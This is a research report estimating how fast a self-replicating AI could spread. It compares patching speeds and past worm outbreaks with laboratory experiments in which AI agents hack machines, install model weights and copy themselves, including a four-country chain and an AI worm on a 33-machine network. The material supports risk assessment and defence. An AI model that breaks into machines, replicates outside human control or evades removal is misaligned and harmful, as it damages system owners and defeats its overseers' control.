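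Windows Update has been faster still. In a study of its records from 300 million users, also cited by Nappa and colleagues, 80% received a patch within 24 hours of its release. If adoption were exponential, that would mean a half-life of about ten hours. The study covered only machines that used the service, and many companies turn automatic updating off.

Phones took longer to patch in the same period. The median was 30 to 40 weeks for flaws in Android's core and device drivers, because each phone maker had to pass the patches on to its own customers. The figures for browsers, phones and Windows Update are all more than ten years old.

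Qualys has newer figures for company equipment, covering 52 well-documented flaws from the KEV catalogue. The median time to close a flaw was consistently under 14 days on laptops, desktops and similar machines, where automatic patching was already in place. Servers and network equipment took months. Routers and switches are embedded devices, which are computers built into equipment that people don't use as computers. A flaw in the Cisco software that runs many of them took a median of 232 days to close.

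| Software or machine | Time until half were patched | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, through Windows Update | less than 1 day | study cited by Nappa and colleagues |
| Chrome, including unused copies | 15 days | Nappa and colleagues |
| Firefox | 36 days | Nappa and colleagues |
| Microsoft Word | 79 days | Nappa and colleagues |
| Android core and drivers | 30–40 weeks | study cited by Nappa and colleagues |
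| Company laptops and desktops | under 14 days | Qualys |
| WebLogic, software that runs business applications on servers | 125 days | Qualys |
| Cisco routers and switches | 232 days | Qualys |

The company medians appear to cover only closed cases, so the true half-lives are probably longer. The range matters more than any average. If an AI doubled every ten days, exponential patching with a half-life of 14 days would allow it two doublings, while a half-life of 232 days would allow 33, enough for billions of copies if there were that many machines. Servers are especially important because a large model needs more memory and computing power than most laptops have. A router could not run such a model, but it could give the AI a path to machines that can.

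### Why companies take so long

The delay comes mainly from testing, downtime, untracked machines, and the number of patches. Atkinson, in *Security Stagflation*, argues that AI has made flaws easy to find and is making patches easier to draft, but that the rest of the work still depends on people. Engineers have to confirm that a patch works and breaks nothing else, schedule the change, install it, and check that it has reached every user.

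Many updates need a restart, and restarting a router or a hospital's database can stop work for everyone who depends on it. Companies therefore limit these updates to agreed periods, often at night or on weekends, and a patch that misses one period has to wait for the next.

Organizations also lose track of machines. Qualys mentions forgotten servers, laptops that rarely connect to the company network, and equipment that departments set up without telling the technical staff. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a widely used programming toolkit, the median time to fix was 49 days, but the average was 266 because the last machines took so long. Flaws that remain unfixed for a year are often on old systems, systems too important to interrupt, or machines whose owner nobody can identify.

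Organisations may not patch a flaw before attacks begin, even when they have a long time to do so. Attackers first exploited the WebLogic flaw 71 days after it became public, yet the average organisation took 242 days to fix it.

Verizon blames the recent slowdown on the volume of flaws to patch. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports that the median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 the year before. In the Qualys data, instances of KEV flaws rose from 69 million to 527 million over four years. Qualys argues that staff worked as fast as ever but had too much to do, citing the steady nine-day median and an average closing time that fell from 32 days to about 24.

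The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. Both closing times exclude instances that are still open, so the average could have fallen partly because many of the slowest cases had not yet closed. Volume had also grown by 145% the year before, yet organisations patched faster that year at every stage of the curve, so more work cannot be the only reason for the setback. Staff may, however, have had spare capacity in the earlier year but not in the later one. A shift towards flaws in servers and network equipment would also have made patching slower overall.

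Atkinson mentions a further objection from FIRST, an international association of security teams. FIRST found that only about 7% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were in the KEV catalogue or had more than a 10% predicted chance of exploitation. The number that organisations urgently need to patch has therefore stayed nearly flat even as the total has risen sharply. This would help a company that can tell which flaws belong to the 7%. It helps less against an AI that writes its own exploits, because the predictions are based on which flaws human attackers have chosen.

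All of Verizon's patching figures predate 2026, when AI began to find many more flaws. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) predicts that those discoveries will add to the patching workload. Security Now!'s *Patch Tuesday à la AI* (2026) reports that CISA has since tightened its patching requirements in response to AI-driven attacks. No survival curve yet shows the effect of either change.

### The cost of patching in a hurry

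Owners have good reason to test patches before installing them, because a faulty patch can disable a machine as thoroughly as an attack can. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of machines.

Whether it is worth delaying a patch to test it depends on how fast the threat grows. If every machine is vulnerable and a company tests a patch for a week, an AI that doubles every ten days grows by about 60% in that time. Many owners would accept that growth to avoid a crash caused by a faulty patch. An AI that doubles every day grows 128-fold in the same week, and waiting could then do much more harm than a faulty patch.

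Organisations can also reduce the danger while they test patches. Qualys recommends isolating vulnerable machines, blocking the traffic that an exploit needs, and using filters that detect attempts to exploit the flaw. Some machines already have such protection, so the survival curves overstate how many an outside attacker could enter. The protection may fail once an AI is inside the network, because a firewall facing the internet no longer blocks it.

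### Is there a speed limit?

Verizon suggests its figures may be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast any process can go while it depends on people to sort flaws, approve changes and wait for maintenance periods. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that Alex Pinto, the lead author of Verizon's report, says telling companies to patch faster is no longer useful advice and recommends dividing networks into separate parts so that an intruder cannot move freely.

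The best evidence for a limit on patching speed is how little the first week has changed. In each of the four years, between 58% and 63% of vulnerability instances were still open seven days after a scanner found them, despite better tools and more pressure from regulators. However, four years of similar results do not prove that companies were unable to improve. The same organisations did better after the first week in 2023–24 than in the years before and after, so their speed was not fixed.

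Automatic deployment shows that computers themselves don't impose this limit. Windows Update reached 80% of its users in a day, and companies that patch laptops automatically fix flaws in them many times faster than flaws in routers. Some organisations also fix flaws before CISA lists them. In 2024–25 they fixed 64 million instances this early, 30% more than the year before, but total instances grew faster, so the share fixed early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

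Qualys, which sells automated patching, concludes that companies must automate the whole process. Its recommendations for servers and network equipment are more cautious. It expects people to keep approving many changes to these systems, with temporary protections in place until the patches are installed. The best results for automatic updating come from personal machines, where a failed update usually affects one user, so they do not show that a bank could safely update its central systems the same way.

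Automation also shortens the half-life of unpatched machines more than the time it takes to patch the last of them. Chrome updated itself, but it still took eight months to be patched on 90% of machines. If automatic patching protected 91% of machines overnight and the other 9% stayed open, an AI that had doubled every ten days would then double every 111 days. One that had doubled daily would still double every 11 days, until it ran out of unpatched machines or defenders removed copies faster than it made them.

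## How past computer worms grew and what ended their spread

Researchers have measured five large worm outbreaks closely enough to compare the worms' growth with the response: Code Red in 2001, Slammer in 2003, Conficker from 2008, Mirai in 2016 and WannaCry in 2017. A patch was available before four of the five outbreaks began. Even so, WannaCry was the only worm that defenders stopped while it was still growing quickly.

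Most of the figures come from network telescopes or sinkholes. A network telescope is a block of unused internet addresses. Ordinary programs have no reason to contact these addresses, so a machine that does is probably searching at random for victims. A sinkhole is a server that defenders set up at an internet name that infected machines are programmed to contact. Both methods count internet addresses instead of machines. Many providers give customers new addresses regularly, which makes one infected computer look like several, while an entire office may share one address. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy saw two million addresses spreading the Code Red worm over two weeks, but never more than about 143,000 in any ten minutes.

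### Code Red

Code Red entered machines through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. The security company eEye disclosed the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July but spread slowly because of a programming mistake. Every copy started its random-number generator from the same value, so they all tried the same addresses in the same order and mostly reached machines that were already infected or immune.

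A version without the mistake began to spread on 19 July, 23 days after the patch. It infected 359,104 machines in less than 14 hours, with a peak rate of more than 2,000 a minute. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives Code Red's doubling time as about 37 minutes, so the real worm grew more slowly than the one in the 2003 containment simulations.

Growth slowed during the day. It stopped at midnight because the copies were programmed to stop looking for victims from the 20th of each month and flood the White House website with traffic instead. According to SpaceDaily, the traffic missed the site because the worm used a fixed numeric address, which the White House webmaster had changed. Before midnight, owners had patched, restarted or disconnected only a few of the infected machines. Restarting a machine removed the worm, which existed only in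 memory, but left the flaw open. So many copies were searching that day that the worm infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch.

The worm was due to start spreading again on 1 August, and the news media covered the date widely. From 24 July, Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the originally infected addresses each day to see whether their owners had installed the patch. The number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5% a day in the last week of July. On 1 August the worm infected about 275,000 machines, 23% fewer than in July, probably because of the patching. The patched share rose from 32% to 64% only after this second outbreak began. Some internet providers also temporarily blocked web traffic and warned customers whose machines were spreading the worm.

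### Slammer

Slammer spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, about six months after Microsoft had patched it. The worm fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes. A copy could send itself to thousands of addresses a second because, unlike Code Red, it didn't have to open a connection to each target and wait for an answer. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total.

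The usual figure for the Slammer worm's doubling time, 8.5 seconds, is probably too long. Researchers estimated that each copy infected about seven machines a minute, or one every 8.5 seconds. New copies start infecting others immediately, so at this rate the number of infected machines doubles in 8.5 × ln 2 seconds, or about six. If the researchers calculated Code Red's 37-minute doubling time the same way, the correct figure is about 26 minutes.

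Slammer's growth slowed after about three minutes because its copies had filled the network connections they were using. Within an hour, many network operators began discarding the worm's traffic. Conditions for filtering were ideal because the worm was easy to recognise and little important traffic used the same channel. The filters relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm.

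Defenders noticed Slammer quickly because it caused so much congestion. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had stopped sending after ten minutes, defenders would probably have taken hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines.

### Conficker

Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows on 23 October 2008 and warned that a worm might exploit it. The Conficker worm began to spread 29 days later. CAIDA's *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* reports that 114,911 addresses were searching for computers to infect in one hour that evening, compared with at most 3,222 per hour before the outbreak.

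*Hybrid Epidemics* (Zhang, Zhou and Chain, 2014) fitted a model to the first day's data, which showed 430,135 infected addresses. Its estimates imply a doubling time of about 90 minutes. In the model, an infected machine stayed active for an average of 156 minutes and infected about 2.2 others in that time. The growth would have stopped if machines had stayed active for an average of only about 70 minutes. Zhang and colleagues counted a machine as recovered after its last probe of the day, even if the owner had only switched it off, so the 156-minute average is a poor measure of how quickly people removed the worm.

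Conficker's spread also departed from random mixing. The worm sent 89% of its probes to random addresses, but 84% of new infections occurred in or next to local networks that already contained an infected machine. In the model, the worm would have died out with random probing alone, but random probes carried it into new networks, where local probing then found many similar machines.

In December 2008, Conficker's creators released a version that also spread through USB sticks and by guessing weak passwords. The worm switched off Windows updates and popular antivirus products. Late in January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, researchers and the organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group. Infected machines looked for instructions at 250 new domain names each day, and the group registered or blocked those names before the worm's creators could use them. *Conficker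 Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes a containment effort that lasted nearly a year. The group cut the creators off from most of the infected machines, but the worm could spread without instructions.

Conficker infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, according to almost six years of sinkhole records analysed in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). The antivirus company F-Secure had thought in January 2009 that defenders had curbed the worm's growth (The Register, 2009). Asghari and colleagues attribute the peak mainly to a shortage of vulnerable machines, although businesses may also have got better at preventing reinfection. All the patches had been available since early 2009, and the first arrests connected with the worm came after the decline had begun.

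SRI International, a research institute, estimated that early in the outbreak the worm's first version had fewer than one million active infections and its second had fewer than three million. It considered the figures in the press too high.

### Mirai

Mirai infected cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying 62 common or factory-set username and password combinations. The original version did not exploit a software flaw, so no patch would have kept it out. Its operators used the infected devices to flood websites with traffic.

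Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, trace the outbreak to 1 August 2016 and give an early doubling time of about 75 minutes. No single doubling time fits their figures well, because Mirai was running on 834 devices within a minute and 11,000 within ten, but then took most of a day to reach 64,500. They suggest that slow devices, a crude method of guessing passwords, or a bottleneck in the servers that installed the worm may have limited its spread.

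The public did not hear of Mirai until the end of August, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. In September the number of infected devices levelled off between 200,000 and 300,000, probably because few devices that accepted the default passwords Mirai tried were left. In late November a new version with an exploit for home routers pushed the total to 600,000, which supports that explanation.

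Defenders probably contributed more to Mirai's decline than to Conficker's. Antonakakis and colleagues think the internet provider Deutsche Telekom's patching of its customers' routers may best explain the fall in infections after the November peak. By late February 2017 about 100,000 infected devices remained, which implies a half-life of about five weeks from the peak. Between September and February, infections fell by 98.5% in Telefónica Colombia's network and by 80% and 90% in two other providers' networks, which suggests that these companies took action. Most of the decline had happened by 23 February, when police arrested a suspect in the router attack.

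### WannaCry

WannaCry encrypted the files on Windows machines and demanded payment. It used an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had patched the underlying flaw on 14 March 2017, 59 days before the outbreak on 12 May. Advice from the SANS Internet Storm Center indicates that Microsoft released the patch for the older Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 only on the day of the outbreak.

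When WannaCry started on a new machine, it tried to contact a particular domain name and stopped if it received an answer. A researcher known as MalwareTech, at the security company Kryptos Logic, activated this "kill switch" by registering the domain on the day of the outbreak. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) estimates that the worm had disrupted a few hundred thousand machines by then. The company does not give a doubling time, but Information Security Buzz reports that the worm may have started spreading on 11 May. If it grew from one machine to 300,000 within two days, its doubling time averaged less than three hours.

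The kill switch stopped the worm from running but not from entering unpatched machines. MalwareTech's *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (2017) reports 416,989 connections to the kill-switch domain by 19 May, almost all from machines where the worm then shut itself down. Kryptos Logic estimates that the kill switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections in about two weeks. This estimate is rough, includes repeated infections of the same machines, and comes from a company describing its own success.

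The kill switch worked only while the server at that domain name could respond. Attackers tried to overwhelm the server with traffic, some of it from devices infected with Mirai, and its operators had to work through the night to keep it running. Some companies and internet providers may also have blocked the name as suspicious, which would have left their own machines unprotected.

### Did a defence arrive in time?

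| Worm | Patch available before the outbreak | Early doubling time | Largest reported size | What ended the growth | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 23 days | 37 minutes, or perhaps 26 | 359,000 | Few machines left to infect, then a built-in stop | 275,000 infected again on 1 August |
| Slammer | About 6 months | 8.5 seconds, or perhaps 6 | At least 75,000 | Congestion, then few machines left | No long-term figure |
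| Conficker | 29 days | About 90 minutes | Several million | Few vulnerable machines left | Nearly a million after six years |
| Mirai | None, as it used passwords | About 75 minutes | 600,000 | Few devices left, then router patches and action by providers | About 100,000 three months after the peak |
| WannaCry | 59 days | Probably under 3 hours | A few hundred thousand before the kill switch | Kill switch | Thousands of machines after two years |

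Code Red, Slammer, Conficker and WannaCry spread because many owners had not installed an available patch. Patching during the outbreak was far too slow to stop them. If patching halves the number of vulnerable machines every 18.5 days and infections double every 37 minutes, the formula for gradual patching gives about a thousand doublings before the spread stops. Code Red needed fewer than 19 to reach all of its victims.

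In the 2003 containment simulations, defenders had to start filtering before the number of infected machines had doubled about nine times. At the reported doubling times, that would take about 77 seconds for Slammer, five and a half hours for Code Red, 11 hours for Mirai and 14 hours for Conficker. Filtering of Slammer began within an hour, which was fast for a human response but much too slow to contain the worm. The public learned of Mirai a month after it appeared, and the Conficker Working Group formed after two months.

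WannaCry's kill switch took effect while the worm was still spreading rapidly because activating it took only one action by one person. After that, each new copy that could reach the kill-switch server shut itself down, so defenders did not have to find each machine or persuade its owner to install anything.

Conficker kept growing because defenders could not get enough computer owners to act, not because it spread too fast. Defenders had two years between its first day and its peak, and they had patches, signatures and lists of infected addresses.

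### How long the remnants lasted

Conficker declined much more slowly than it had grown. According to Asghari and colleagues, the number of infections fell by 37% a year in the median country, a half-life of about 77 weeks. At that rate, a million infections would take about thirty years to fall to one. In many countries the worm declined more slowly than the use of the Windows versions it could infect, so owners of infected machines were replacing them less often than other users replaced theirs.

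Several governments and industry groups set up centres to help internet providers notify the owners of infected machines and clean them. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker grew more slowly, peaked lower or was cleaned up faster in countries with such centres. One explanation is that providers ignored Conficker because its creators no longer controlled it. Two North American providers that did warn customers told the researchers that some repeatedly ignored the warnings and others soon caught the worm again.

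WannaCry also persisted after its outbreak. TechSpot's *WannaCry still lies dormant on thousands of computers* reports that 630,000 addresses contacted the kill switch during one later week. PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there's an internet outage* gives 220,648 for a single day, which shows how much such counts depend on the period they cover. Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock* reports that the worm was still affecting thousands of computers more than two years after the outbreak. Sophos, an antivirus company, reported that its detections of the worm appeared to be at an all-time high. Detections count attempts to infect protected machines, so they show that copies were still spreading but not how many machines were infected.

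Machines infected by a worm that no longer has an operator are often open to other attackers. Asghari and colleagues compared the addresses of machines infected with Conficker with those in GameoverZeus, a more recent and more dangerous network of infected machines. Over six weeks, about 15% of the GameoverZeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker records. Machines changing addresses may have inflated that overlap, but it was still 6% when they compared the lists day by day.

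### Defence, design and luck

Code Red, Slammer and Conficker slowed or stopped spreading mainly because they had few machines left to infect, and defenders had little to do with it. The internet kept working during the outbreaks.

Patches installed before an outbreak did more to limit the spread of worms, because they left fewer machines to infect. By January 2009, about two-thirds of machines had the patch for Conficker. Without it, the worm could have infected many more. Earlier patching also made Code Red's second outbreak smaller than its first.

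The worms' authors also limited their spread, sometimes by mistake. Code Red stopped on a fixed date, and Slammer overloaded the network connections it needed to spread. A bug in Conficker kept its random search to a quarter of all internet addresses. WannaCry contained a kill switch, which Kryptos Logic believes was a botched attempt to detect researchers' test systems. Anyone able to edit the program could have removed the switch. The antivirus company Kaspersky found a version without it within days, but Information Security Buzz reports that this version did not seem to be spreading, possibly because of a bug.

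Sources disagree about how much luck was involved in stopping WannaCry. Mackenzie attributes the worm's defeat to a researcher's lucky break. Kryptos Logic objects that the researcher, MalwareTech, registered the domain name as part of his normal work tracking malware, though he did not know at first that it was a kill switch. His routine made him likely to find the kill switch, but defenders were lucky that WannaCry had one.

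Luck also limited the damage. Slammer carried nothing designed to harm the machines it infected. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who analysed it, told the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version could have erased their hard drives. WannaCry would probably have spread much further if its creators had released it before the March patch. Days after Code Red's first outbreak, *we should all be uncomfortable with the extent to which luck* (claffy, 2001) quoted a CAIDA analysis, which concluded that the internet owed its stability to luck "rather than proactive diligence".

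These five worms may give too bleak a picture of defence, because they are famous for having spread. Moore and colleagues list several worms between 1988 and 2001 that reached only limited numbers of machines. After studying WannaCry, defenders were also able to contain a close copy that used a different kill-switch name. It had only three known victims when Kaspersky reported on it. Researchers had quickly taken control of the new kill-switch names, and many organisations had already tightened their defences.

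### Hardening between outbreaks

Defences also improved from one outbreak to the next. Leder and Werner (2009), in *Know Your Enemy*, call 2003 and 2004 the big years of internet worms, and say that about four years passed before the next one, Conficker. In 2004 Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall by default, so most machines no longer accepted unexpected connections from outside. By Conficker's time, internet providers and companies were blocking many of the channels worms had used. A Kaspersky researcher quoted in eWeek's *Millions Hit with Windows Worm as Infection Spreads* said this made it very hard for a worm to enter a company's network from outside, and thought infected USB sticks were probably carrying Conficker past those barriers.

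Microsoft also used automatic updates to deliver a tool that removed common malware. Together, these changes resemble enemy accumulation, but they built up over years and across several worms, too late to stop the outbreaks that prompted them. The four-year gap is weak evidence that the changes worked, because attackers may have turned to quieter methods for other reasons.

The improvements did not protect every kind of machine. Antonakakis and colleagues argue that Mirai succeeded because makers of cameras and routers had not adopted practices that two decades of worms had made normal on desktop computers. Mirai escaped many of the accumulated defences by infecting a different kind of machine, which was a form of enemy release. WannaCry spread without such a change, attacking Windows through the same network channel that Conficker had used more than eight years earlier.

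Defences also built up unevenly across countries. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's peak in different countries, adjusting for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Technological development and software piracy rates together explained 78% of the variation. At the same level of development, countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their copy. Asghari and colleagues therefore recommend that security updates install by default on every machine, including those running unlicensed software.

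## How fast AI systems can copy themselves

Slammer, the fastest of the five worms, was 404 bytes long. An AI with its own model is hundreds of millions of times larger, and only some machines can run it, so it should spread more slowly. The only measurements of copying speed come from laboratory experiments. Results from one imply that the number of copies could double in about an hour under ideal conditions. In another, the average doubling time was about 38 hours.

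### What the AI has to copy

To work independently on a new machine, an AI agent needs its weights, supporting software and suitable hardware. The weights take up most of the space. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at the security research group Palisade Research in which AI agents broke into machines and installed working models there. The largest model they installed, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has about 119 gigabytes of weights and is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it.

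Transferring 119 gigabytes takes at least 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second, and about 13 hours at 20 megabits per second. Smaller models transfer faster. The same study included a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), which would take up about 26 gigabytes in the same format.

The supporting software includes a program that runs the model and an agent program that carries out the model's commands. Both are small compared with the weights, but they have to work with whatever the new machine already has installed. Some models that broke in easily failed at this stage. OpenAI's GPT-5 gained full control of the target in 45 of 47 runs and transferred the weights in 20, but it never got the copied model to run.

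Large models also need GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once. The 122-billion-parameter model ran on two data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the smaller Qwen models ran on one. Most office computers and routers have no comparable hardware, whereas a worm like Conficker could run on any Windows machine with the flaw it exploited.

An AI can install only its agent program on a new machine and have it send requests to a model running elsewhere. Such a copy installs quickly and runs on weak hardware, but it stops working if it loses contact with every machine that runs the model.

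### Tests without a break-in

Early experiments at Fudan University in Shanghai tested only copying. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told two AI agents to replicate themselves and gave them no further help. The agent using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B model succeeded in nine of ten trials, and the one using Meta's Llama 3.1-70B succeeded in five. These copies ran on the same device as the originals, although an earlier trial had produced a working copy on a second machine. Both agents could also get a copy to make another copy when the researchers asked.

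The Fudan group then tested 32 models in ten trials each (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). The researchers gave each agent the login details for a separate virtual machine, so it still did not need to break in. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once, and the best succeeded in 70% of trials. One successful model had only about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. The researchers stopped each trial after two hours for models with more than 30 billion parameters and after 40 minutes for smaller ones, limits based mainly on file transfer times. A successful copy therefore took less than two hours, and possibly much less.

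Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that Pan has since seen models, after only a little prompting, break into remote computers and copy themselves there to gain more resources.

*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the component skills separately: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running outside human control. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 groups, or nine groups when given the hardest versions of the tasks. A model that fails these tasks probably cannot replicate itself, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine the steps.

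By the third quarter of 2025, the leading models were good at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to install copies and keep access to machines, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success rates in AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and it had no evidence that any had tried to replicate spontaneously. The tests don't measure how fast a population of copies would grow.

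### A chain of copies across four countries

Air and colleagues tested the break-in and the copying together. They told each agent which machine to attack and counted a run as successful if a newly installed model answered requests on that machine. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Released | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
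| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | – | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | – | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | – | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead, because their developers keep their weights private. The 81% for Opus 4.6 is therefore how often it installed a different, weaker model. Refusals also lowered some models' success rates. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of all its runs.

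Copies of the 122-billion-parameter model could carry on the attack, but less reliably. They succeeded in 9% of runs against a second machine and 6% against a third, again excluding refusals. Each machine had a different flaw, so the lower rates may reflect harder targets as well as less capable copies.

In a separate test, Air and colleagues started the 27-billion-parameter model on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, an average of 54 minutes each, which is within the 30 to 60 minutes the researchers give for a typical copy.

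### From the time per hop to a doubling time

Each hop in a chain adds one copy, so after three hops there were four copies, including the original. If every copy had kept making new ones at the same pace, there would have been eight, with a doubling time of 54 minutes. That would have required every attempt to succeed, each copy to work as fast as the original, and each to always have a new target that no other copy was attacking.

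Failed attempts lengthen the doubling time. If each attempt takes a time a and succeeds with probability p, the average number of copies grows by a factor of 1 + p in that time. The doubling time is then

T = a × ln 2 / ln(1 + p).

If each attempt takes 54 minutes, whether or not it succeeds, the number of copies doubles in about 63 minutes at a success rate of 81%, 2.2 hours at 33%, and about 11 hours at 6%. The four-country chain was also lucky if each hop had the model's usual one-in-three chance of success, because three hops in a row would then succeed only once in 27 tries.

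Palisade built a public simulator that extends its results to a larger population. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Opus 4.6 produced 13,000 copies in 12 simulated hours, which implies a doubling time of about 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and Palisade calls the result an upper limit.

It also assumes every copy has Opus's abilities, while the copies in the experiment were Qwen models. If each attempt took 54 minutes and succeeded 19% of the time, one copy would become only about ten after 12 hours. At the smaller Qwen model's 33% success rate, it would become about 46. To keep Opus's success rate, each copy would need Opus's private weights or continued access to Anthropic's service, which Anthropic could cut off.

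### A worm on a 33-machine network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues measured how a whole population of worm copies grew. They built an AI worm around an open-weight model that fits on one GPU and released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The network imitated a company's, with Linux and Windows machines and devices such as cameras and printers. Each run lasted seven days without human help.

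On average the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. The longest line of descent in a run averaged 5.1 generations, and two runs reached seven. Across all the runs, the worm made 954 attempts and produced 306 copies, about one for every three attempts. When an attempt failed, other copies often tried the same machine again, and sometimes succeeded.

The worm grew from one copy to an average of 21.4 in 168 hours, including the machine it started from. That is about 4.4 doublings (log₂ 21.4 ≈ 4.4), or an average of one doubling about every 38 hours.

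The 38-hour average doubling time is too long for the first doublings and too short for the last, because the population did not grow exponentially. The number of infected machines rose in a roughly straight line at first and then more slowly. Infecting half the network took about five days, or about seven hours per machine. At that pace, going from one copy to two takes seven hours, but going from eight to 16 takes more than two days.

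The experiment's computing setup may partly explain the straight line. To save equipment, Guan and colleagues ran all 15 networks at once on a shared pool of 30 GPUs, which could handle about ten requests at a time for each network. Five machines in each network represented computers with GPUs, but capturing them added no GPUs to the pool. Once enough copies were competing for the same GPUs, more copies could not produce proportionally more attacks. The worm also had fewer targets left as it spread, and the remaining ones were harder to break into.

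Guan and colleagues warn that the shared pool may have made their timings too fast, because an attacker who started with a single GPU would have had less computing power at first. Later in the spread, the pool could have made the timings too slow, since a real worm would have gained computing power as it captured GPUs. In a separate test, the researchers gave the worm full control of machines with real GPUs. It set up both the model and a new copy of itself in 69% of 32 attempts, compared with 94% when the new copy relied on a model elsewhere.

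Other conditions also favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw and could reach all the others, and none ran security software. The experiment tested how well an AI could attack different kinds of machine, not whether it could find a few weak ones among many that were well protected. In *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Page (2026) reports that some outside experts saw no reason to panic.

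The worm could use flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended. Three machines had such flaws, disclosed in April and May 2026. The worm received public information about them while it was running and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching any one flaw may therefore not be enough to stop it.

The worm was much slower than the four-country chain. Its longest lines of descent averaged up to 33 hours per generation, compared with 54 minutes per hop in the chain. The agents in the chain had the address of their next target, and each target had one simple flaw. The worm had to explore the network and choose its own targets, and it needed hundreds of responses from its model per target. Guan and colleagues expect the worm to become faster as models and processors improve.

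### What would limit growth on the internet

Air and colleagues think the main difficulty outside the laboratory would be finding machines that have suitable GPUs, can be reached from the internet and are weak enough to break into. Only a small share of internet-facing servers have such GPUs, but the total number is large. Guan and colleagues estimate from sales figures that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, and that most of them have enough memory for the worm's model.

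If, in a hypothetical case, an AI could reach and control one in a thousand of 20 million GPUs, and each GPU supported one copy, a single copy would need about 14 doublings to fill all 20,000. That would take about 13 hours if the number of copies doubled every 54 minutes, or about 23 days if it doubled every 38 hours. A limited supply of GPUs would therefore cap the number of copies but not necessarily slow the early growth.

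Copies that use a model running on another machine could spread to many more computers, but each GPU can serve only a few of them at once. In the worm experiment, one GPU handled roughly three to six requests at a time, depending on the type of GPU. An AI with only one GPU could install its agent program on a thousand office computers without attacking any faster.

Smaller models could ease this limit. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* reports an October 2026 warning from Anthropic that small models could copy themselves onto televisions and household appliances. Bonifacic's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026) considers the danger less new than it seems. Worms such as Mirai have already infected household devices, but they did not need to run a language model. A model small enough for a television would also have to be capable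 enough to break into the next device.

Transfer time also limits how fast an AI can copy itself. Moving 119 gigabytes over a 100-megabit connection takes about three times as long as a whole hop in the four-country chain, which used a smaller model on rented data-centre machines. A copy that sends its weights to several machines at once must also split its connection among them. An AI based on a public model could avoid sending the weights by downloading them again from a public source, as some agents in the Palisade tests did without being told to. An AI with private weights would have to send them to every new machine itself.

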